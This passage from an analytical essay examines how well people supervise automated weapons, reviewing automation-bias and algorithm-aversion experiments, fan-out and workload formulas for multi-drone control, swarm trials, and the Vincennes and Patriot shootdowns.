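Skraaning and Jamieson responded in 2024 by questioning what counts as an automation failure. Laboratory experiments mostly use failures in which the software stops or misses something for no visible reason. In several airline accidents, however, the automation worked as designed but received false information. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the power while the aircraft was still approaching Amsterdam. The crew noticed the loss of speed too late. An air-defence computer could likewise apply its rules correctly to a false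 altitude and label an airliner a missile.

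## Why do people accept a machine's wrong advice?

A crew can still catch a false label by checking other evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking. Proposals for rules on autonomous weapons rely on this finding more than on any other from supervisory control research. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names. Flight simulator studies provide good evidence for it. The evidence from military tasks is thinner, and some recent experiments suggest that soldiers distrust the software instead.

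### Omission and commission errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied the problem with NASA in the 1990s, described two errors that automation bias can cause. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Suppose an officer uses software that scans drone video for civilians and weapons. If she overlooks a family in a courtyard because the software raises no alert, she makes an omission error. If the software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher and she approves an attack even though the video shows the truck carrying hay, she makes a commission error.

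Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the engine warning system gave a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

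The pilots might have shut down the engine out of caution, since ignoring a real fire is usually worse than losing a healthy engine. But they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so they knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Mosier also found that more experienced pilots were more prone to the other kind of error, omissions.

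### Students with and without an aid

The false fire alarm has no obvious comparison, because a pilot without the warning system could not have received the message. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared people with and without an aid in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

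| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, while the others missed 3% of them. This comparison is the best evidence that the aid itself caused the omissions. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, and all but one student followed at least one. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, overstates that last figure by claiming that the students "almost always" followed wrong directives, when on average they resisted about a third of them.

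Aviation Today called the difference between the groups alarming but didn't mention that the aided students did better overall. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. That trade-off is good for a task like pressing buttons at waypoints but worse for a weapon, where a wrong attack may do far more harm than a missed opportunity.

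The aid was correct on 88% of the events and the people using it on 89%, so they did hardly better than the aid would have done alone. If officers treated a targeting system the same way, they would approve about four of every six wrong recommendations. The students also had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen, which officers do not have.

### Do people fail to look, or look and not believe?

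A person who follows wrong advice may never have seen the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the machine more. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with imaginary scenarios that presented the machine's advice and the contrary evidence equally clearly. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to an airport varied.

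The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, whether or not it was a computer, though some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. A similar test with 69 students and a car's oil-pressure warning averaged −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors in the simulator mostly fail to check the other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. This fits the pilots, who knew of five other fire indicators and acted on one message. It is less certain that this explanation holds everywhere, because the students risked nothing by choosing an answer on paper and had exact reliabilities to compare. A weapon's operator won't have a figure for how often the software is right about this kind of truck in this kind of light. But if Skitka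 is correct, it matters a great deal whether the video of the truck is already on the operator's screen or takes half a minute to find.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

Skitka's main explanation was that people take the route that requires the least thought. Following a prompt is easier than reading four gauges, and it usually gives the right answer. But if the prompts saved effort, we might expect the aided students to rate the task as easier than the others did, report trying less hard, or do better at keeping the symbol on its target. They did none of these.

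People may also defer to a computer as they would to an expert, because they think it knows more than they do. But blind faith can't explain why the students followed most of their aid's wrong directives against gauges they knew to be perfect, since they underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that its directives were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today suggested that self-doubt might play a part, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has noticed something he missed.

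Sharing a task with a machine may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. When people share a task with each other, psychologists call this effect "social loafing". In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Among the students with the aid, those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" also followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had already done.

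Cummings extended this idea to weapons. She argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do and treat the decision as the computer's. Her evidence is indirect. One source is a set of interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Another is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people more readily gave what they believed were electric shocks to someone out of sight. Milgram's participants obeyed a man in the room, so his results support her claim about distance better than her claim about computers.

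The causes probably differ from case to case. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user and therefore a single cure, usually more training or a new procedure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces part of the problem to displays and feedback, which can mislead even highly trained pilots.

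### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles

Noel Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings as proof that approval control of weapons produces automation bias, and concludes that the law should not accept such control. The 2006 paper he cites, on moral buffers, reports no experiment of its own. The study that fits his description appears in Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

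The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some circling while they waited for a target. If an enemy air-defence launcher began transmitting, the controller would have to choose quickly which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether a computer should recommend one.

Sixty-four engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia took part in the experiment, which used paper instead of a computer. After about an hour and a half of training, each student received a printed grid of missiles and targets that already showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to decide. The student circled a missile while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. Each student did this twice, once with the plain grid and once with symbols that ranked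 three missiles from best to worst. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that they had but the algorithm could not take into account.

Cummings and Guerlain called this a comparison between levels 1 and 2 of the ten-level scale, although ranking a short list is closer to level 3 in the version they printed. Sharkey treated it as approval control, the third of his five levels. But the students chose among several missiles for a target somebody else had already selected, and never had to ask whether the target was lawful.

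The recommendation made the students significantly faster but had no significant effect on their overall accuracy (p = 0.222, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five). But students given a wrong recommendation gave significantly more wrong answers than students given a right one (p = 0.024).

That result is compatible with automation bias but doesn't establish it. To show that bad advice misleads people, an experimenter has to compare bad advice with no advice on the same problem. A difference between bad and good advice could also arise because good advice helps, or because the problem with the extra intelligence was harder. The statistics are also doubtful, because Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers, but by their own description gave the right and wrong recommendations to different students. They were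 more careful than some who later relied on their work, writing that the test did not establish cause and effect. As a precaution, they left recommendations out of the next prototype.

A better comparison comes from an experiment they cite, Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those given accurate advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse. This is much stronger evidence that a recommendation can mislead a trained person, though the task was not military.

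### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the question in a much larger group, surveying about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

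After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

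People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, people with a little more were inclined to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little overestimate what they know. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so "the most background" mostly meant having heard of AI, used it or done some programming. The result is a reason to worry about officers who have had one short course, but it provides little evidence about specialists.

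The survey also differs from approval control in that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so changing their answer meant admitting a mistake. An officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no answer of her own to defend, and may accept it more readily than the participants did.

### Cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and the survey respondents 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for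 age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores gave rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for survey respondents.

The researchers thought that military education might explain the gap, but acknowledged that they could not prove it. A difference in skill might also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets averaged 77% and the public averaged 52%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores, but this only partly settles the question, because five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

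The cadets also distinguished better between advisers, changing 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The young members of the public responded almost equally to both. Neither group's responses differed significantly between an algorithm and a human analyst, although those of the full nine-country sample did. At least among these younger people, much of what looks like automation bias may be a readiness to take advice from people as well as machines.

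### When people reject good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the neglect of useful automation "disuse". "Algorithm aversion" is a more recent term for rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. An officer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a clinic makes this mistake, which can kill as many people as following a wrong recommendation.

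Kahn and colleagues reported that aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably inflated. They describe analyzing rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of those, or 519, would have included AI advice. The analysis includes 516 rounds, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice. The published totals don't make clear how often people rejected a useful correction.

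The strongest evidence of algorithm aversion among soldiers comes from *Black Box Warfare*, which tested a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The experiments found strong evidence of aversion, although critics of such systems had feared automation bias. The aversion was greatest when an attack would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and features that explained the system's output reduced it.

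This finding seriously challenges the assumption that officers will approve whatever a screen recommends. The participants were military personnel and the interface resembled one in use, whereas the Tomahawk experiment used students and paper. But people who know that researchers are watching may take more care over a simulated strike than they would over a real one after dozens of others that week.

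"Aversion" may also be the wrong word for some of these refusals. Rejecting a recommendation is a mistake only if the recommendation was right, and people may not agree on whether a strike that would kill many civilians is right. An officer who hesitates over such a strike could be doing what the law of proportionality requires. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar difficulty in enforcing the AI Act, because an overseer's bias is hard to prove if the correct decision is unknown.

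### What tips the balance

Whether people trust a machine too much or too little depends partly on its record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found significantly more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The complacency experiments had shown the same pattern for missed faults. People get little practice catching errors when a system is nearly always right, and they learn to ignore one that raises frequent false alarms. The same targeting software could therefore produce aversion in its first month and automation bias in its second year. Most experiments last an hour or two, so they would not detect such a change.

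Other tasks and the effort of checking also matter. In the simulator, students had to manage a joystick and look away from the prompt to check it. In the scenarios, they had both sources in front of them and nothing else to do, and the bias disappeared. High stakes seem to make people more cautious about the advice, at least when they can see those stakes, since the Israeli personnel were most sceptical when the expected harm to civilians was high. But if the software underestimates that harm, the officer loses the cue that would have made her hesitate.

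Approval and veto control may also lead to different errors. Psychologists have found that people blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer in doubt may therefore prefer to do nothing, which holds up the attack under approval control but lets it go ahead under veto control. None of these experiments compared the two types of control for an attack, so this remains a prediction.

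Sometimes the people who set the procedures, rather than the operator, trust the machine too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require soldiers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such procedures may doubt every recommendation and still approve it.

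## How many machines can one person supervise?

How carefully an officer checks one machine depends partly on how many others she supervises. Armed forces have long wanted one person to control several drones, although a single Predator drone needed a crew of two in 2007. Robotics researchers have developed formulas for the number of machines one person can handle, and these also apply to an officer reviewing targets that software proposes.

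### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard, which includes working out what is wrong. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time and fan-out as ways to judge a robot and its controls. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula:

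fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search an area for 120 seconds before it needs new instructions (the neglect time), and giving them takes 30 seconds (the interaction time). While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to instruct four others, so she can handle five in total. A designer could raise this to nine by doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds or by halving the interaction time to 15. For an armed drone, however, halving the interaction time might also halve the time she spends looking at the target.

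Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first timed how long a simulated search robot ran by itself before it reached its goal or got stuck. The figures were too high because real users didn't leave the robots alone for that long. They redirected a robot when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave it a short journey because they didn't trust it with a long one. So Olsen and Wood instead measured how long robots stayed active after each command. But an active machine, such as a moving car, may still need so much attention that one person can't control two.

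Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and remembering may too, so adding a sixth drone can delay help to the other five. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search, but found no such plateau for some other tasks.

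For a weapon, "acceptable performance" has to include more than staying in the air. A loitering munition might circle for an hour without trouble, but its neglect time is at most two minutes if a bus could drive into the target area within that time and the munition can't recognise a bus.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator immediately notices every machine that needs her and that no two need her at once. Cummings and Mitchell dropped both assumptions by adding waiting time:

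fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or wait unnoticed because she has lost situation awareness. If each drone in the example waits for 5 seconds in a queue and 15 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out is 120/50 + 1, or 3.4, so the operator can handle three drones instead of five.

This correction is rough because a drone in a queue is waiting for the operator to finish with another drone, and the formula has already counted that time as interaction. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

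They applied it to an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers. The drones started with planned routes and targets, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. In three versions of the interface, they also armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth, the computer did this unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

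Drones waited unnoticed for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues. Including these delays cut the predicted fan-out in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. For the veto version it fell by 36%, even though that version relieved people of much of the work. Another version warned participants of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble, and they could not effectively control even the four they had.

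Only three people used each version, so the percentages are imprecise. Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying them freely to other tasks. Their measure also counts delays but not mistaken attacks. If an operator had failed to veto a strike on the wrong target, the drone would still have fired on time, and her fan-out would not have fallen.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine results from earlier simulations. One person could effectively control at most one drone when they had to navigate it and operate its sensors, and four or five vehicles when the computer helped with navigation and the person approved its proposals for the mission. The highest number was 12, for Tomahawk missiles that navigated by themselves while a person still approved changes to their missions. Much of the gain can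 therefore come from automating the flying, without giving up human approval.

In most of these experiments, "effectively" meant that expert observers found the performance acceptable, a standard that can hide serious errors. In one experiment with four, six or eight simulated combat drones, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct. At the higher levels of automation, they destroyed more things that were not targets. The designers settled on four drones per person.

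### Is 70% busy the limit?

Utilisation is the share of time an operator spends actively working. The operator with five drones spends 30 seconds on each in every 150-second cycle, so her utilisation is 100%. Cummings and Mitchell reported that people who are busy more than 70% of the time perform significantly worse. By that standard she should have only three drones, which would keep her busy 60% of the time. A fourth would raise this to 80%.

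Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (2011), traced the threshold of about 70% utilisation to two main sources. In 1978 Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic control and found that delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%. A later experiment with several drones supported the same figure. The evidence therefore covers a few tasks in which people handle a stream of separate requests, and none required them to judge whether an attack was lawful.

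Queueing theory helps explain the delays, but it doesn't single out 70%. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is the average interaction time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. The table shows this wait for an average interaction time of 30 seconds.

| Utilisation | Average wait before the operator starts |
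|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds |

As an operator gets busier, requests wait longer for her attention, and the wait grows at an increasing rate with no sudden jump. The tolerable delay depends on the task. If the operator has 30 seconds to veto an attack, many requests will expire before she reaches them, even when she is busy only half the time.

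Lee and colleagues also found no sudden rise in errors in their experiment, in which 28 students adjusted the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students worked in bursts separated by short breaks. As the share of time they had worked since the start of the last break rose from a third to 90%, their error rate climbed steadily from about 28% to 36%. The experiment doesn't quite test the 70% figure, which refers to a whole session, and the students, who had five minutes' practice, made many mistakes at every level. Still, 70% seems more useful as a warning to planners than as a boundary between safe and unsafe work. Low utilisation isn't safe either. Mackworth's observers missed jumps of a pointer when they had almost nothing to do but watch it.

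### Reviewing targets

An officer who spends ten minutes on each proposed target can review six an hour. If she spends 20 seconds on each, about as long as some reviews in actual targeting have reportedly taken, she can review 180. Keeping her below 70% utilisation would reduce these figures to four and 126 an hour.

If software proposes 60 targets an hour, ten-minute reviews would fully occupy ten officers, or require 15 if none is to be busy more than 70% of the time. With 20-second reviews, one officer could handle every target and be busy for only a third of each hour. Her utilisation would be low, but she would have no time during a review to telephone an observer or compare the target with older images. Utilisation measures how busy she is, not whether each review is long enough to find a mistake. A limit on the number of engagements, which some draft rules include, has the same weakness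 unless it leaves enough time for each one.

The formulas also give every request equal weight, so a drone with a weak battery counts the same as one about to fire at an ambulance. A sensible operator would deal with the ambulance first, but she may not know which request is which until she has opened both.

A supervisor's average workload also doesn't show how many requests for help arrive at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of single robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube to estimate that one person helping ten of them would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait. If all ten robots asked for help at the same time and each needed 30 seconds, the last would wait four and a half minutes. Drones on the same mission are especially likely to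 need help together, because the same jamming or unexpected air defences can affect them all.

Lee and colleagues found that errors did not build up from one burst of work to the next, but none of their trials lasted more than 20 minutes, so they did not test fatigue over a long shift. An officer who reviews targets all night may not recover as well during a 30-second break.

### One person and a hundred drones

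Fan-out assumes that each machine needs separate attention. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so a single command can direct dozens of them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in field exercises at urban training sites as part of its OFFSET programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one exercise that tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

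*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the workload of OFFSET's swarm commanders. A commander chose a "play", a prepared group manoeuvre, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering individual vehicles. According to Oregon State University, where Julie Adams works, the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that in the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions. ZME Science reported that the overload often came more from devising new tactics and reassigning tasks than from the number of robots.

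This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm of real vehicles outdoors, but much weaker evidence that the person could supervise its attacks. Choosing a play takes about the same effort for ten drones as for 100, but checking what each drone is about to hit takes ten times as long for 100. A few minutes of overload may not spoil a search, but it would last through many 30-second veto windows. The commanders were also most overloaded when the plan had to change, which is when a decision made before the mission is most likely to be out of date.

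Companies and armed forces are increasingly testing systems designed to let one person control many drones. The French firm Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*, 2026). In January 2026, Chinese state television described a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which it said a single soldier could control more than 200 drones (Asia Society, 2026).

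Combat experience lags behind these demonstrations. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current technology as one operator controlling several platforms rather than a true swarm, and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian strategic bombers, "swarm-like". But President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, which is a fan-out of one.

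Large numbers can also mean that the person has very little to do with each drone. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation claims that one person can control its swarm of 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). In a 2026 video from Chinese state media, the engineers say that the drones can complete a mission with no signal and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". If that is true, the drones never need the operator, so their neglect time is as long as the mission and the fan-out would be enormous. One person could launch 1,000 of them as easily as 96, but would have no way to stop an attack once the signal was lost.

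## What happened when people supervised real weapons?

Official inquiries into air-defence accidents provide the best field evidence on how people supervise weapons, because the investigators could compare the crews' testimony with technical records. The US Navy crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 had overlooked correct information from its computer. In 2003, US Army missile crews acted on wrong information from their computers and destroyed a British and an American warplane. The evidence on software that helps officers choose ground targets is much weaker, since it consists largely of anonymous testimony and official denials.

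### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and was climbing on its way to Dubai. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

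The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before, intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes was also in a gunfight with Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

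The first mistake concerned the airliner's transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Militaries use these codes to tell friends from enemies, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Aegis recorded only one code from Flight 655, of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. But an operator at a separate console saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the console to listen near Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

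Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to. After the operator announced a possible F-14, a colleague attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screens. Anyone who looked at the screens after that saw a person's guess displayed alongside the radar data. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

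The second mistake was about altitude. Aegis recorded a steady climb until the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. But in the last minute, the sailor who passed on tactical information repeatedly reported that the airliner was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats also had the correct figures in front of him but did not check them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

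Captain Rogers relied on what his crew told him and on the large screens, which could not show altitude. He was busy with the gunboats and first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Once it came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

The computer had the altitude right, but the crew followed one another, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Training the crew to be more sceptical of computers would not have saved the passengers, and might have made the crew less likely to look at the altitude.

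It is still unclear why the sailor reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) points instead to a change in the airliner's track number, the label that operators use to call up its data. Aegis had changed the number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then referred to an American aircraft far away. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead.

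The inquiry's records offer some support for this explanation. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported that their "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots, but Flight 655 was flying at about 380. This could be a coincidence, and the investigators found no sign that both aircraft had the same number at the same time. If the track number did cause the error, the interface was partly at fault, not just the crew's state of mind.

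The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. Crowe had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but both statements were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

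The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, exchanged radar data with the Vincennes but did not have Aegis. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat, so a crew could interpret the situation correctly at the time. The comparison is not quite fair to the Vincennes, because one of the captain's reasons was that the aircraft would not pass close to the Sides.

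People also approved the launch. An operator on the Vincennes pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong keys. Several people had to take deliberate steps before the launch, but none of those steps required anyone to check the altitude, so adding another button press would have made the procedure longer without making it more careful.

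### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

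Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered an IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and the Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

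The crew queried the Tornado's transponder and received no reply. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also had no codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and much of the crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, so they could not see the wider air picture.

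The crew had about a minute to decide. Their Army training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributing factors. Here, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that Patriot fired by itself. US investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

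This case looks much more like automation bias than the Vincennes case does, because the crew trusted a wrong label. But they had very little other evidence to neglect, and the one check they made seemed to confirm the label. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, since waiting would have meant risking their lives on the computer being wrong. Better communications or narrower criteria would probably have done more to protect the Tornado than a warning about bias.

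### The American F/A-18

Patriot has two operating modes. Operators have approval control in semi-automatic mode and veto control in automatic mode, as John Hawley explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

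In April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the supposed target, its seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and that he died instantly.

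Because of the precaution, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A person gave the order that led to the launch, but he did not understand what it would do.

The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and based on hindsight. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and probably didn't know for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

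The F/A-18 loss is a clear case of veto control going wrong, but the Tornado loss is less clear. Hawley blames both on reliance on automatic mode, whereas the Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew decided to engage the Tornado and launched the missile. The difference matters because Noel Sharkey uses the Patriot shootdowns as evidence against veto control. His 2018 paper, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, also dates them to 2004 instead of 2003, though the British minister Ivor Caplin did not publish the findings on the Tornado until May 2004.

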